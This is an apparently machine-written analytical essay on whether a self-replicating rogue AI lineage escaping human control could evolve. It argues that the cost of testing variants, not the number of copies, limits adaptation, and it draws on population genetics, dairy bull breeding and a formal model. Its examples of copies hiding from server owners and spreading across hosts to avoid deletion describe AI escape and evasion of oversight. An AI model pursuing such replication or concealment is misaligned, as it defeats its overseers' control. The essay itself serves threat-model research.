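# How the cost of testing variants limits the evolution of a rogue AI lineage

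## Copies, variants and tests: what limits adaptation

A rogue AI lineage is a line of AI copies that runs and reproduces outside human control. One worry is that, because it reproduces, it can evolve. Later copies might get better at finding computers to run on, or at staying hidden, without anyone having planned it. Arguably, the number of copies matters much less to this danger than it seems to, because a lineage can adapt only as fast as its resources allow it to run and evaluate modified versions of itself.

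Suppose a language model copies its weight file, the list of numbers that training produced and that determines how the model behaves, onto a million machines. Some copies will survive, and others will be deleted, for example by a server owner who notices the electricity bill. The survivors are bit for bit the same as the deleted ones, so the lineage is no better at surviving than it was before. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, compares several ways a language model could reproduce and classes exact file copying as one that replicates but cannot evolve.

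Heritable variation is missing. Natural selection needs members of a population to differ in ways that affect how well they reproduce and that their offspring inherit. A *variant* here is a copy that differs from its parent in a way it passes on, whether in its weights, its code, its prompts or the notes it stores between runs. The *fitness* of a variant is the expected number of lasting descendants it leaves in its real environment. Hintze similarly counts only viable offspring, since a child that cannot reproduce adds nothing to later generations.

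There is an exact equation behind the puzzle. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, applies to AI a piece of bookkeeping that biologists know as the Price equation. If $f$ is fitness and $\bar f$ its average over the population, then from one generation to the next

$$\text{change in } \bar f = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\bar f} + \text{average fitness difference between offspring and parent}$$

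where the average on the right gives more weight to parents with more offspring. The variance term is the part due to selection. If half the population has fitness 1.0 and half has 1.2, selection raises the average by about 0.009 in one generation, and it does so whether there are a hundred copies or a million, since the number of copies appears nowhere in the formula. If all copies are identical the variance is zero, and so is the gain. (Harris has in mind AIs whose reproduction humans still control by allocating computing power. The equation holds for any reproducing population, rogue or not.)

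In biology, the offspring term is usually negative, because most mutations that have any effect are harmful. An AI that rewrites its own code on purpose could make the term positive, and the lineage would then improve even without selection. This is probably the most obvious way around the argument.

### Census size and effective population size

Better variants don't always outlast worse ones. Suppose a lineage has two variants on five machines each, and one is slightly better at avoiding detection. If a data center loses power and takes down four copies of the better variant, that variant may well disappear. Geneticists call it *drift* when chance, rather than merit, determines which variants persist. Drift is stronger in smaller populations, for the same reason that ten coin tosses are much more likely to come out lopsided than ten thousand.

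The strength of random drift depends on the *effective population size*, written $N_e$, which usually differs from the *census size*, the number of copies that exist at a given time. A população of a million copies may therefore not let small advantages show as well as its census size suggests. $N_e$ is the size of an idealized population that would show the same random drift as the real one. In the idealized population, each member of a new generation gets its parent by a random draw from the old generation, so every member of the old generation has the same chance of leaving offspring.

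Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, worked out what this means for habits and skills that people copy from each other. Their case is closer to software than most of genetics is, because one model can have any number of imitators. For a population of constant size $N$ in which each individual has a single parent, they give

$$N_e = \frac{N-1}{\sigma^2}$$

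where $\sigma^2$ is the variance in the number of offspring per parent. In the idealized population $\sigma^2$ is about 1 and the two sizes agree. When a few parents leave most of the offspring, $\sigma^2$ goes up and $N_e$ goes down.

Effective population size ($N_e$) also depends on past population sizes. Deffner and colleagues describe a population of 1,000 that had shrunk to 10 individuals ten generations earlier and then recovered. Its effective size is only about 92, the harmonic mean of one generation at 10 and nine at 1,000. For humans, they cite a genetic effective size of around 10,000 against a census size of almost 8 billion. A census can therefore overstate $N_e$ by many orders of magnitude, though they also mention a mosquito species whose effective size is 3.69 times its census size.

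The effective population size $N_e$ that a lineage needs depends on how large an advantage selection has to act on. Let $s$ be a variant's selective advantage, so $s = 0.02$ means 2 percent more descendants per generation. *Molecular Population Genetics* (Casillas and Barbadilla, 2017) puts the borderline at $N_e s = 1$. Drift decides the variant's fate when $N_e s$ is well below 1, and selection does when it is well above 1.

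For clones with $s = 0.02$, the borderline falls at an effective size of 50. A lineage with $N_e = 10$ has $N_e s = 0.2$. By the textbook formula $(1-e^{-2s})/(1-e^{-2N_e s})$, a single new copy with the 2 percent advantage has about a 12 percent chance of eventually taking over this population, compared with 10 percent for a copy with no advantage.

 The advantage has barely changed its odds. With $N_e = 5{,}000$ the product is 100, and the same copy has a chance of about 3.9 percent against 0.02 percent for a copy with no advantage, which is nearly 200 times better. (Both figures assume that census and effective size are equal. Note also that the better variant still dies out 96 times in 100, because every new variant starts as a single copy and is easy to lose.)

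### The tested number

A rogue AI lineage can have a small effective population size and still adapt quickly. Suppose a lineage of a million copies tests a thousand variants, picks the one that looks best and overwrites every machine with it. One parent has then left a million offspring and all the others have left none. The variance in offspring number is 999,999, and the formula from Deffner and colleagues gives an effective size of exactly 1, the smallest possible as far as drift is concerned. But if the lineage picked well from the thousand variants, it has adapted quickly.

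A small effective population size can result from strong selection as well as indicate weak selection, and HIV is a real example. Liu and Mittler (2008), in *Selection dramatically reduces effective population size in HIV-1 infection*, note that a chronically infected patient carries roughly 10 to 100 million productively infected cells, while most studies put the virus's effective size at about 1,000. In their model, repeated takeovers by variants with a 10 percent advantage reduce the effective size by a factor of 300 or more, unless the virus shuffles its genes at very high rates. HIV still adapts fast. In one patient they cite, the immune system recognized 25 short stretches of viral protein, and mutants largely replaced 17 of them over four years.

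So the thesis needs a different quantity. Call it the *tested number*: how many distinct variants a lineage runs and evaluates in one round of selection. It obeys a simple formula:

$$\text{tested number} = \frac{\text{testing budget}}{\text{cost per test}}$$

The budget can be in dollars, hours of computing time or task runs, as long as the cost per test uses the same unit. A "test" is the whole evaluation of one variant, which may include many tasks. The thesis is that the number of tests the budget covers replaces the census size in estimating how fast a lineage can adapt.

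The tested number is only loosely analogous to effective population size in genetics. Effective population size measures drift, while the tested number measures how many candidates there are to choose from, and so how strict the choice can be. Noise in the tests corresponds to drift, because a mediocre variant that happens to get easy tasks can become the parent of all later variants. If the tests are noisy enough, selection can be almost random even when the tested number is large.

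On this view, census size still matters somewhat if the machines that host the copies can also run tests, because more machines then mean a larger testing budget. An identical copy that spends its time on other work adds nothing to that budget. One could object that live copies are tested just by surviving or failing, without a separate test, but whether that is so depends on how a rogue lineage would operate.

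### The gain from picking the best variant

A lineage can test $K$ variants and keep the one with the highest score. *Sampling with Costs* (Skufca and ben-Avraham, 2015) gives a short derivation of the gain from this kind of selection, for job interviews and mate choice.

Let $X$ be how far a variant's true fitness lies above the average, and suppose $X$ follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation $a$. The test adds a random error $Y$, also normal, with standard deviation $b$. The test gives only the score $W = X + Y$.

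- High scores are partly luck, so the best estimate of $X$ is smaller than the score. For a variant that scores $w$ above average, the expected true advantage is $w \cdot a^2/(a^2+b^2)$.
- Scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. The highest of $K$ scores lies, on average, some number $\kappa_K$ of these standard deviations above the mean.
- Multiplying the two gives the expected true advantage of the winner:

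$$\text{gain} = \kappa_K \times \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}} \times a$$

The factor $\kappa_K$ is the *selection intensity*, which is how many standard deviations the chosen variant's score lies above the average. The fraction is the *test accuracy*, the correlation between a variant's test score and its true fitness. The last factor is the standard deviation of true fitness among the variants. Breeders have long used the same product. Lorenz (2013), in *Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection*, gives it as the basic rule for the response to selection in crops. The paper also describes how every breeding program with a fixed budget must choose between testing more candidates, which raises the intensity, and replicating each candidate more, which raises the accuracy.

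Selection intensity grows very slowly with the number of variants tested. The tables in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* give 1.54 for the best of 10 and 2.51 for the best of 100. An approximation from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, gives 3.24 for the best of 1,000. Going from 10 variants to 1,000 therefore roughly doubles the intensity. Accuracy can change by much more than that, so it matters a great deal how the budget is split between testing more variants and testing each one more accurately.

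### One budget, four ways to spend it

Suppose a lineage has the resources for 10,000 task runs per round of selection, each scored pass or fail. The variants' true pass rates average 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so about two thirds of the variants lie between 48 and 52 percent. Assume for now that making variants takes no resources and that the true pass rate counts as fitness. The lineage divides the runs equally among the variants and keeps the one with the highest score.

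Begin with 1,000 variants on 10 tasks each. A single pass/fail run at a 50 percent pass rate has a standard deviation of 50 points. Averaging over 10 runs divides this by $\sqrt{10}$, which leaves a test error of 15.8 points. The accuracy is then $2/\sqrt{2^2+15.8^2}$, or about 0.13. With an intensity of 3.24 and a true spread of 2 points, the gain is $3.24 \times 0.1255 \times 2$, about 0.8 points. The same steps for three other ways of dividing the budget give:

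| Variants tested | Tasks per variant | Test error (points) | Test accuracy | Selection intensity | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 15.8 | 0.13 | 3.24 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.0 | 0.37 | 2.51 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 400 | 2.5 | 0.62 | 1.97 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.78 | 1.54 | 2.4 |

Testing 1,000 variants yields about a third of the gain from testing 25 for the same money. The larger number raises the selection intensity by about two thirds but cuts the accuracy to a fifth. If 1,000 variants each attempt 10 tasks, the top scorer will almost certainly pass nine or ten of them, but its true pass rate will probably still be a little under 51 percent. With hundreds of ordinary variants in the test, at least one is likely to score that high by luck.

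(The bell-curve formula is slightly too generous in this first case, because scores out of ten come in coarse steps and several variants can tie. Counting the outcomes directly gives a gain nearer 0.7 than 0.8.)

Testing too few variants is also a mistake, though a milder one here. With 10 variants, the test is quite accurate, but there are few to choose from. The best split is around 17 variants with just under 600 tasks each, and it still gains only 2.5 points. Any number of variants from 10 to 25 comes within about 4 percent of that gain.

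Cattle and sheep breeders know this hump-shaped curve well. *Optimum family size for progeny testing in populations with different strains* (Miraei Ashtiani and James, 1993) restates a result that Alan Robertson published in 1957. When a breeder can record only a fixed number of offspring, the best number per sire balances the accuracy of each sire's test against the intensity of selection among sires. Robertson's rule of thumb for that number is $0.56\sqrt{T/h^2}$, where $T$ is the total number of offspring tested per sire selected and $h^2$ is the heritability, the share of the variation in single records that comes from inherited differences.

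The rule also works for the pass/fail example. True differences make up 4/2,500, or 0.0016, of the variance of a single run. Since a sire passes on only half of his genes, differences between sires make up $h^2/4$ of the variance, so the equivalent heritability is 4 × 0.0016, or 0.0064. With $T = 10{,}000$, the rule gives 700 tasks per variant, or about 14 variants, and a gain within 1 percent of the best possible. Miraei Ashtiani and James also found that the curve of gain is rather flat near its peak. Dekkers, Vandervoort and Burnside (1996) found the same in *Optimal size of progeny groups for progeny-testing programs by artificial insemination firms*, where a simulated dairy population made the fastest genetic progress with 57 to 61 daughters per bull.

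The best split between the number of variants and the number of tasks per variant depends on how much the variants differ. If the true spread were 5 points instead of 2, real differences would be easier to see, and testing 100 variants on 100 tasks each would narrowly beat testing 25 on 400. If the variants barely differed, almost any test would be a waste. Skufca and ben-Avraham advise that you "just pick one" if you can't tell the items apart.

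This also means that a higher tested number is not always better. The cost per test in the thesis formula is partly a choice, so a lineage can always raise its tested number by testing each variant badly. The number of variants it can test well enough limits adaptation, and that number depends on its budget of task runs. With ten times as many task runs, and the best split at each budget size, the gain in the example rises only from 2.5 points to about 4.

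Cheaper tests help in a similar way. Skufca and ben-Avraham consider a searcher who pays for each sample and stops when the next one isn't worth its price. If 10 samples are optimal at one price, about 70 are optimal at a tenth of that price, and the expected best rises from 1.54 to 2.38 standard deviations above the mean.

The gains described so far are per round. *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* divides the gain by the length of the breeding cycle to get progress per year, and the same calculation applies to a lineage of AIs. A test that takes a month slows adaptation even if it uses almost no computing time.

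The example also assumes that the pass rate is fitness, which strongly favors the lineage. In reality a lineage would mostly use a *proxy test*, an easier measurement that stands in for fitness. Coding tasks, for example, are easier to score than the ability to keep a server for six months without anyone noticing. If true pass rates correlate with fitness at only 0.5, and the noise in the test is unrelated to fitness, every accuracy in the table halves. Running more tasks would measure the pass rate more precisely, but it wouldn't strengthen the correlation between true pass rates and fitness.

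### What the argument leaves open

This argument combines ideas from several fields and shouldn't be attributed to any single author. Drift and effective population size come from population genetics, and the trade-off between the number of variants tested and the accuracy of each test comes from breeding and statistics. Other parts come from recent work on AI. Harris discusses AIs that design their descendants, and *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models how competing AI lineages gain and lose shares of a population. Together, these parts give a clear prediction, but the arithmetic doesn't show how well it fits any actual system.

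Some open questions concern the cost of testing. Does adaptation speed up when tests become much cheaper, or does something else become the bottleneck? How should an agent that pays to test every variant decide when to stop looking? How much does it cost today to evaluate one new version of an AI agent that rewrites its own code, and how far can partial or shared tests reduce that cost before accuracy falls?

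The other open questions are about whether the thesis applies at all. An agent that can tell which of its own changes are improvements without scoring them on tasks might need hardly any tests. It is also unclear whether language models that actually reproduce, with mutations and a fixed amount of computing power, behave as the formula suggests. The last question is how large a testing budget a rogue lineage could have, since it would have to find and keep its own computers.

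## Dairy cattle breeding: what happened when testing became cheap

Around 2009, dairy breeders began to replace a field trial that cost tens of thousands of dollars per bull with a DNA test that cost a few hundred. National databases recorded how fast herds improved before and after, so we can measure how a cheaper and faster test affects the rate of improvement. People choose the parents in dairy breeding, which makes it a simpler case than a rogue AI lineage.

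### Judging a bull by his daughters

Weigel, VanRaden and colleagues point out in *A 100-Year Review* that nearly every trait dairy breeders care about appears only in females. A bull passes half of his genes to each daughter, so breeders judged a bull by his daughters, a method called *progeny testing*. They mated a young bull to ordinary cows on many farms, waited for the daughters to grow up, and compared their milk with that of other cows. The effort was worthwhile because artificial insemination lets one good bull father many thousands of calves.

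*Strategy for Applying Genome-Wide Selection in Dairy Cattle* (Schaeffer, 2006) gives a timetable for testing bulls among Canadian Holsteins, the breed that dominates milk production. Breeders mate an elite cow to a selected bull in month 0. Her son is born in month 9 and has his test matings in month 21. It takes 500 to 800 matings to get 100 daughters with records. The daughters are born in month 30, have their first calves in month 54 and finish their first milking period in month 64. The breeding company waits until then, more than five years after the bull's conception, to decide whether to keep him.

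Testing a bull cost about C$50,000, which covered his feed and housing, the semen, the test matings and payments to farmers for keeping records. At 500 bulls a year, the total was C$25 million. Companies kept perhaps 20 of the 500, so they spent C$1.25 million for each bull that passed. American companies spent less per bull. *New Technique to Tap Bulls for Breeding* (Suszkiw, 2006) reports that they tested 1,200 Holstein bulls a year for about $30 million, or $25,000 each.

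The number of bulls tested each year in the United States had hardly changed in twenty years. *Estimates of Genetic Trend in an Artificial Insemination* reports 545 bulls tested in 1975 and 1,273 in 1986. Money was probably not the only limit, since testing each bull also required hundreds of cows on farms that kept good records.

### Predicting merit from DNA

*Genomic prediction* is a proxy test that estimates an animal's merit from its DNA. It uses markers, which are places where the DNA of different animals often differs by a single letter. Geneticists begin with a training set of animals that have both DNA samples and performance records, their own or their daughters'. From these they estimate how much each marker adds to or subtracts from milk yield. As Jenko, Wiggans and colleagues, in *Cow genotyping strategies for genomic selection in a small dairy cattle population*, explain, they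 can then score animals that have no records at all. In its simplest form the score is a sum:

$$\text{predicted merit} = \sum_j x_j \hat\beta_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of a given letter that the animal carries at marker $j$, and $\hat\beta_j$ is the estimated effect of one copy. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* (Wiggans and Carrillo, 2022) reports that American evaluations sum over 78,964 markers and then combine this sum with other information about the animal's family.

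The main advantage of the DNA test is that breeders can use it on a newborn calf. They could always have bred from year-old bulls, but they would have had to choose them by pedigree. The DNA test can distinguish between full brothers, which have the same pedigree.

Schaeffer assumed that the DNA test would have an accuracy of 0.75, somewhat below the 0.85 that an earlier simulation had found. Schaeffer also used 0.75 for progeny testing with 100 daughters, which looks low, since the standard formula gives about 0.96 for a trait with a heritability of 0.4. In practice the DNA test is less accurate than progeny testing for young animals, as *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* acknowledges. So breeders were replacing progeny testing with a somewhat less accurate test that was available five years sooner.

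The DNA test cost C$500 per animal, a hundredth as much as a progeny test. Under Schaeffer's scheme, breeders test 1,000 cows and 500 bull calves a year and buy the best 20 calves, for a total of C$850,000 instead of C$25 million.

To predict genetic gain, Schaeffer divides selection into four paths. The *generation interval* of each path is the average age of the parents when their offspring are born. The draft of February 2006 uses these values:

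| Path | Selection intensity | Accuracy, progeny test | Accuracy, DNA test | Interval, progeny test (years) | Interval, DNA test (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fathers of bulls | 2.06 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 10 | 1 |
| Fathers of cows | 1.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 6 | 1 |
| Mothers of bulls | 2.42 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Mothers of cows | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3 | 3 |

Gain per year is selection intensity times accuracy, summed over the four paths and divided by the sum of the generation intervals. Progeny testing gives 4.68/24, or 0.195 genetic standard deviations a year. The DNA test gives 4.55/6, or 0.758, nearly four times as much.

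That was too optimistic. An interval of one year is impossible, because a bull that mates at one year old is 21 months old when his calves are born. The published version of Schaeffer's paper gives the more modest figures of a 92 percent cut in the cost of proving bulls and a doubling of genetic change.

The sum of intensity times accuracy fell slightly, from 4.68 to 4.55, so all of the predicted acceleration comes from getting the results sooner. Both schemes test 500 young bulls a year, so in this comparison the lower price only saves money.

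### The record since 2009

The United States released its first official genomic evaluations in January 2009. *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals* (García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues, 2016) used the national database to measure their effect on Holsteins after seven years. The generation interval had dropped from about 7 years to less than 2.5 for fathers of bulls, and from about 4 years to nearly 2.5 for mothers of bulls. Genetic gain per year had risen by about 50 to 100 percent for milk, fat and protein yield. It had risen three- to fourfold for fertility, lifespan and udder health, which had barely improved or had got worse in the years before.

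So Schaeffer's prediction of a doubling was about right for yield, if slightly high. Wiggans and Carrillo report a similar change in net merit, an index of the lifetime profit expected from an animal's genes. Among Holstein bulls entering service, it rose by $40 a year from 2005 to 2009 and by $85 a year from 2011 on. But it had risen by only $13 a year from 2000 to 2004, so progress was already speeding up before the DNA test arrived. A simple before-and-after comparison may therefore overstate the test's effect.

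The gains in France were smaller. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) found that annual gain rose by 50 percent in Montbéliarde bulls, 71 percent in Normande and 33 percent in Holstein, while generation intervals shrank by factors of 1.7, 1.9 and 2 respectively. If each generation of Holsteins had improved as much as before, halving the interval would have doubled the annual gain. It rose by only 33 percent, so each generation improved about a third less than before. A less accurate test would have this effect, but other changes in the breeding program could too.

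For milk yield, the acceleration came mostly from the shorter wait rather than the lower price. García-Ruiz and colleagues found that the superiority of the chosen parents over the average stayed fairly stable for yield traits, and Wiggans and Carrillo attribute the doubling of gain primarily to the halved generation interval.

Breeders ran far more tests. Cole's *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement* reports that the American database holds more than 10 million genotypes (DNA test results), 677,705 of them from males. That averages roughly 40,000 males a year since 2009, although the figure includes other breeds and foreign animals. Going from 1,200 candidates to 40,000 raises the selection intensity for the single best one from about 3.3 to 4.2. Testing more than thirty times as many candidates would thus add only about a quarter to the gain per generation, even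 if accuracy didn't suffer.

The old test measured fertility and health poorly. For a trait with a heritability of 0.04, the records of 100 daughters give an accuracy of about 0.71 for their father, compared with 0.96 at a heritability of 0.4. At the lower heritability, a cow's own single record gives an accuracy of only 0.2. Genomic prediction can pool the records of every animal in the training set that carries a given marker, which helps most when each record is nearly all noise. This probably explains much of the three- to fourfold increase, and García-Ruiz and colleagues found that selection on these traits had become considerably stronger. Breeders may also have started to give health more weight.

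### More tests and a smaller effective population

A breed with millions of tested animals can still have a small effective population size, because so few bulls become fathers. With $N_m$ fathers and $N_f$ mothers, the textbook formula is

$$N_e = \frac{4 N_m N_f}{N_m + N_f}$$

If 20 bulls father the whole next generation, $N_e$ is about 80, even with a million cows. Picking those 20 from 50,000 calves instead of 500 doesn't change it. If better information leads breeders to use only the best 10, $N_e$ drops to about 40. In real breeds it tends to be lower still, because the best bulls are often related and the most popular ones leave far more calves than the rest.

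Makanjuola, Miglior and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of genomic selection on rate of inbreeding and coancestry*, estimated the effective size of the North American Holstein population at 43 to 66 animals. They calculated this from the rate at which inbreeding rises, where inbreeding is the chance that an animal's two copies of a gene both come from one copy in a shared ancestor. If this chance rises by $\Delta F$ per generation, the effective size is $N_e = 1/(2\Delta F)$. Their estimates of $\Delta F$ were 0.75 to 1.16 percent for Holsteins born from 1990 to 2018, and 1.19 to 2.06 percent for the ten years that included genomic selection. The later rates give an effective size of about 24 to 42 by the same formula.

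More animals were being tested, but the breed's effective population size had fallen. Schaeffer had hoped it would rise, because a test that also works on cows might reduce the breed's dependence on a few famous bulls.

*Genomic analysis of inbreeding and coancestry* (Tenhunen, Thomasen and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer before-and-after comparison. The effective population size of Nordic Holsteins fell from 54.3 before genomic selection to 42.8 after it. In Nordic Jerseys it stayed about level, at 29.4 and 30.3, so a decline isn't inevitable. *Opportunities of Genomics for the Use of Semen Cryo-Conserved in Gene Banks* describes the Dutch-Flemish Holstein program, which around 2000 adopted a method that limits how much closely related parents contribute and also changed its breeding goals. Inbreeding fell for a while, but after genomic selection was introduced in 2010, it rose by 1.8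 to 2.8 percent per generation.

Some newer estimates of effective size are higher. *Estimating Linkage Disequilibrium and Effective Population Size Across Generations in Holstein Cattle* (Salehi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2025) gives values from 74 in France to 171 in Poland. These values are not good evidence of a recovery, because they come from a different method, based on how strongly markers along a chromosome are correlated, and some of the samples are very small (20 animals for the Netherlands). Only the Polish value is higher than that country's estimate for ten generations earlier. *What Role Does Inbreeding Play in Genetic Base Changes?* (Cole, 2025) reports that expected future inbreeding in the United States rose from 7.5 percent for the reference group of Holstein cows born in 2015 to 9.4 percent for the group born in 2020.

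So far the shrinking effective population size hasn't stopped progress. In *Limits to Selection in U.S. Dairy Cattle After Several Generations*, Cole and Null (2026) asked how good a Holstein could get from DNA already in the breed. Using 9.1 million genotypes, they combined the best existing version of each of the 30 chromosomes into an imaginary animal with a net merit about 2.5 times that of the best real one. The calculation assumes that genetic effects add up, and they warn that a real cow like this might be unable to eat enough or keep her temperature stable.

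The danger from inbreeding is in the longer run. *Linkage- and ROH-based genomic relationship matrices for IBD based management*, from March 2026, warns that inbreeding uses up the genetic variation that later selection needs and can also harm health and fertility. Cole said in the trade magazine Hoard's Dairyman that gains on the overall index still outpace the losses from inbreeding, but that nobody knows whether to expect a slow decline or a sudden crash.

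### Why the DNA test goes out of date

Most markers don't affect milk yield themselves. They predict it because they lie close to a gene that does, and calves usually inherit the two together. But chromosomes swap pieces whenever an animal makes eggs or sperm, and a swap can separate the marker from the gene. If swaps separate a particular pair 1 percent of the time, they will have separated it in nearly 10 percent of lines of descent after ten generations. The marker still gets its old score in those animals, although the gene next to it may be a different version. Wiggans and Carrillo say this is why geneticists need new data to re-estimate the scores.

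A simulation of a livestock population supports the explanation. *Incorporating information of causal variants in genomic prediction* kept the same training set while the simulated population went on breeding, and prediction accuracy fell. Adding the genes responsible for 80 percent of the genetic variation to the markers slowed this loss for one of the prediction methods.

The test also works best on close relatives of the training animals, because relatives share long stretches of DNA that few swaps have broken up. *Genomic evaluation of residual feed intake in US Holstein cows* reports that reliability, which is accuracy squared, was 18.2 percent lower than in the training set for animals that shared fathers with it, and 38.6 percent lower for animals at least four generations removed. Accuracy itself was about 10 percent and about 22 percent lower, respectively. Faster breeding makes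 this worse, since four generations now pass in far fewer years.

Old data can make predictions worse. *Single-step genomic BLUP (ssGBLUP) effectively models small cattle populations* reports that removing the oldest genotypes, which came from only 5 percent of the bulls, improved predictions for Israeli Holsteins. The method still overestimated the bulls with the highest scores.

Breeders can eventually check a bull's DNA test against the performance of his daughters. In April 2026 the Holstein bull Blakely received his first evaluation based on daughters. According to *Holsteinstier Blakely kann Milchleistung und Fitnesswert nicht bestätigen* (Fankhauser, 2026), his scores for body shape held up very well, but those for milk and for the breeders' fitness index did not. One bull is weak evidence against the test, since a test with an accuracy of 0.75 will get many individual animals wrong.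 Breeders only learn about such errors because farmers keep measuring cows.

The C$500 price therefore leaves out part of the cost. Schaeffer excluded the cost of building the first training set, and proposed a group of herds with about 10,000 cows so that geneticists could re-estimate the marker effects every year or two. Genotyping those cows would cost C$5 million at the start, several times the annual cost of the selection scheme. Breeders already had the measurements they needed from decades of milk recording and progeny testing. When genomic selection began, many people asked whether they could cut back on recording. Cole answered in 2025 that continued data collection is essential.

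## A mathematical model of an agent that pays for each variant

Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* models an AI agent that decides for itself how many variants to test, as dairy breeders decide how many bulls to test. In each generation, the agent produces variants, pays for each one and keeps the best. The paper's formulas give the speed-up from testing more variants and the point at which another variant is no longer worth paying for.

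### What a badly adapted population loses

Suppose copies of an AI can rent servers from company A or company B, and every month one of the two companies finds and deletes all the copies it hosts. Each copy at the other company leaves $m$ copies for the next month. (The companies are only an illustration and don't come from the paper. Any two actions would do.) Let $p$ be the chance that A is the safe company in a given month, and let $f$ be the inherited probability that a copy chooses A. In a large population, a fraction $f$ of the copies rent from A, and the expected logarithm of the monthly growth factor is

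$$\log m + p\log f + (1-p)\log(1-f)$$

This is largest when $f = p$. If A is safe 60 percent of the time, the population grows fastest in the long run with 60 percent of its copies at A. If all of them were at A, the population would die out the first time B was the safe one.

*Growth regret* is the growth that a population gives up by having the wrong $f$:

$$R = p\log\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

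With $p = 0.6$ and $f = 0.4$ the regret is 0.081, so the population's growth factor per generation is about 8 percent smaller than it could be. With $f = 0.5$ the gap to the best behavior is half as large, and the regret is 0.020, about a quarter as large. Near the optimum, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, which is why a factor of 2 recurs in the formulas below.

### Natural selection, learning and search

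In the numerical example of Lo and Zhao, $p$ jumps from 0.4 to 0.6 and stays there. One copy in 10,000 already has $f = 0.6$, and the rest have $f = 0.4$. The paper compares three ways for the population to recover. It measures each by its *adaptation rate* $\kappa$, the long-run rate at which the logarithm of the regret falls per generation. At $\kappa = 0.7$, the regret roughly halves each generation.

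With natural selection alone, no copy ever changes its behavior. The adapted copies multiply faster, by 0.081 per generation on the log scale, and gradually replace the others. The adaptation rate is twice that advantage, or 0.162, but the population benefits only after a long delay, which Lo and Zhao call the seed penalty. Starting from one in 10,000, the adapted copies need about $\log(10{,}000)/0.081$, or 114, generations to make up half the population. If the adapted group starts as a single copy, the delay is longer in a larger population, reaching about 170 generations in a population of one million.

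The second mechanism adds learning that offspring inherit, as when a model passes on its updated weights. In each generation, the maladapted copies close a fixed share $\lambda$ of the gap between their behavior and the best behavior. After $t$ generations, a fraction $(1-\lambda)^t$ of the gap is left, so $\kappa = -2\log(1-\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.10$, $\kappa$ is 0.211.

Very weak learning is worse than none. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the population takes 223 generations to eliminate 99 percent of its regret, compared with 145 under natural selection alone. The slow learners improve just enough to stop the adapted copies from replacing them, but then take a long time to finish adapting.

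The third mechanism adds search. Before the learning step, the agent makes $n$ variants. Each of them closes a random share of the gap, anywhere from nothing up to a maximum $\rho$, the *reach* of a variant. An outside evaluator picks the variant closest to the best behavior, and the agent continues from that one. If $U^*$ is the largest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{new gap} = (1-\lambda)(1-\rho U^*) \times \text{old gap}$$

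Taking logarithms and averaging gives the adaptation rate:

$$\kappa = -2\log(1-\lambda) + 2G_n(\rho), \qquad G_n(\rho) = \text{average of } -\log(1-\rho U^*)$$

The first term is the contribution of learning, and the second is the contribution of search. Lo and Zhao simulated 200,000 histories with $\lambda = 0.10$ and $\rho = 0.5$. On average, the population needed this many generations to reduce its regret:

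| Mechanism | 10% of regret left | 1% left | 0.1% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Learning | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Search with 1 variant | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Search with 2 variants | 2.7 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Search with 5 variants | 2.2 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| Search with 10 variants | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

Most of the speed-up from search comes from the first variant, which cuts the time to reach 0.1 percent from 33 generations to 9.0. This part of the gain comes from the assumption that every variant is an improvement, not from testing, because an agent that makes only one variant has nothing to choose between. Choosing among ten variants accounts only for the further drop to 5.2 generations.

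### Why extra variants help less and less

If $\rho = 1$, a single lucky variant can close almost the whole gap. In this case the gain from search has a simple form:

$$G_n(1) = 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1n$$

The same sum gives the average lifetime of the last of $n$ light bulbs to fail, if each bulb lasts one year on average and a working bulb is equally likely to fail at any age. The first failure comes after $1/n$ years on average, the next $1/(n-1)$ years later, and the last bulb burns alone for another year. For a single variant, $-\log(1-U)$ has the same distribution as the lifetime of one bulb, and the best variant corresponds to the last bulb to fail.

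The sum grows without limit, but only about as fast as the logarithm of $n$. It is 2.9 for ten variants, 7.5 for a thousand and 14.4 for a million. An agent that tests a million variants instead of a thousand pays a thousand times as much for nearly twice the gain.

If $\rho$ is below 1, the gain also has a ceiling:

$$G_n(\rho) < -\log(1-\rho)$$

At $\rho = 0.5$ the ceiling is 0.693. One variant gives 0.307 and ten give 0.609, which is 88 percent of the ceiling. An unlimited number of variants could close only half of the gap per generation, and learning then closes a tenth of the rest. At this pace, the regret takes five generations to fall to 0.1 percent of its starting value. With ten variants it takes 5.2 generations, so adding more variants saves at most about a fifth of a generation.

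This agrees with the thesis that extra copies add little, but it is stronger than the thesis requires. The ceiling exists because Lo and Zhao put a hard limit on what one variant can achieve. The earlier bell-curve model for picking the best of $K$ variants has no such limit, so the gain keeps rising slowly as $K$ grows.

### Choosing how many variants to pay for

Lo and Zhao let one generation of learning cost one unit and each variant cost $c$ units. The long-run cost of adaptation is then

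$$C(n) = \frac{1+cn}{\kappa} = \frac{1+cn}{-2\log(1-\lambda)+2G_n(\rho)}$$

The numerator is the cost of a generation, and the denominator is the progress the agent makes in that generation. The paper proves that $C(n)$ falls and then rises as $n$ grows, so there is always a best number of variants, which can be zero.

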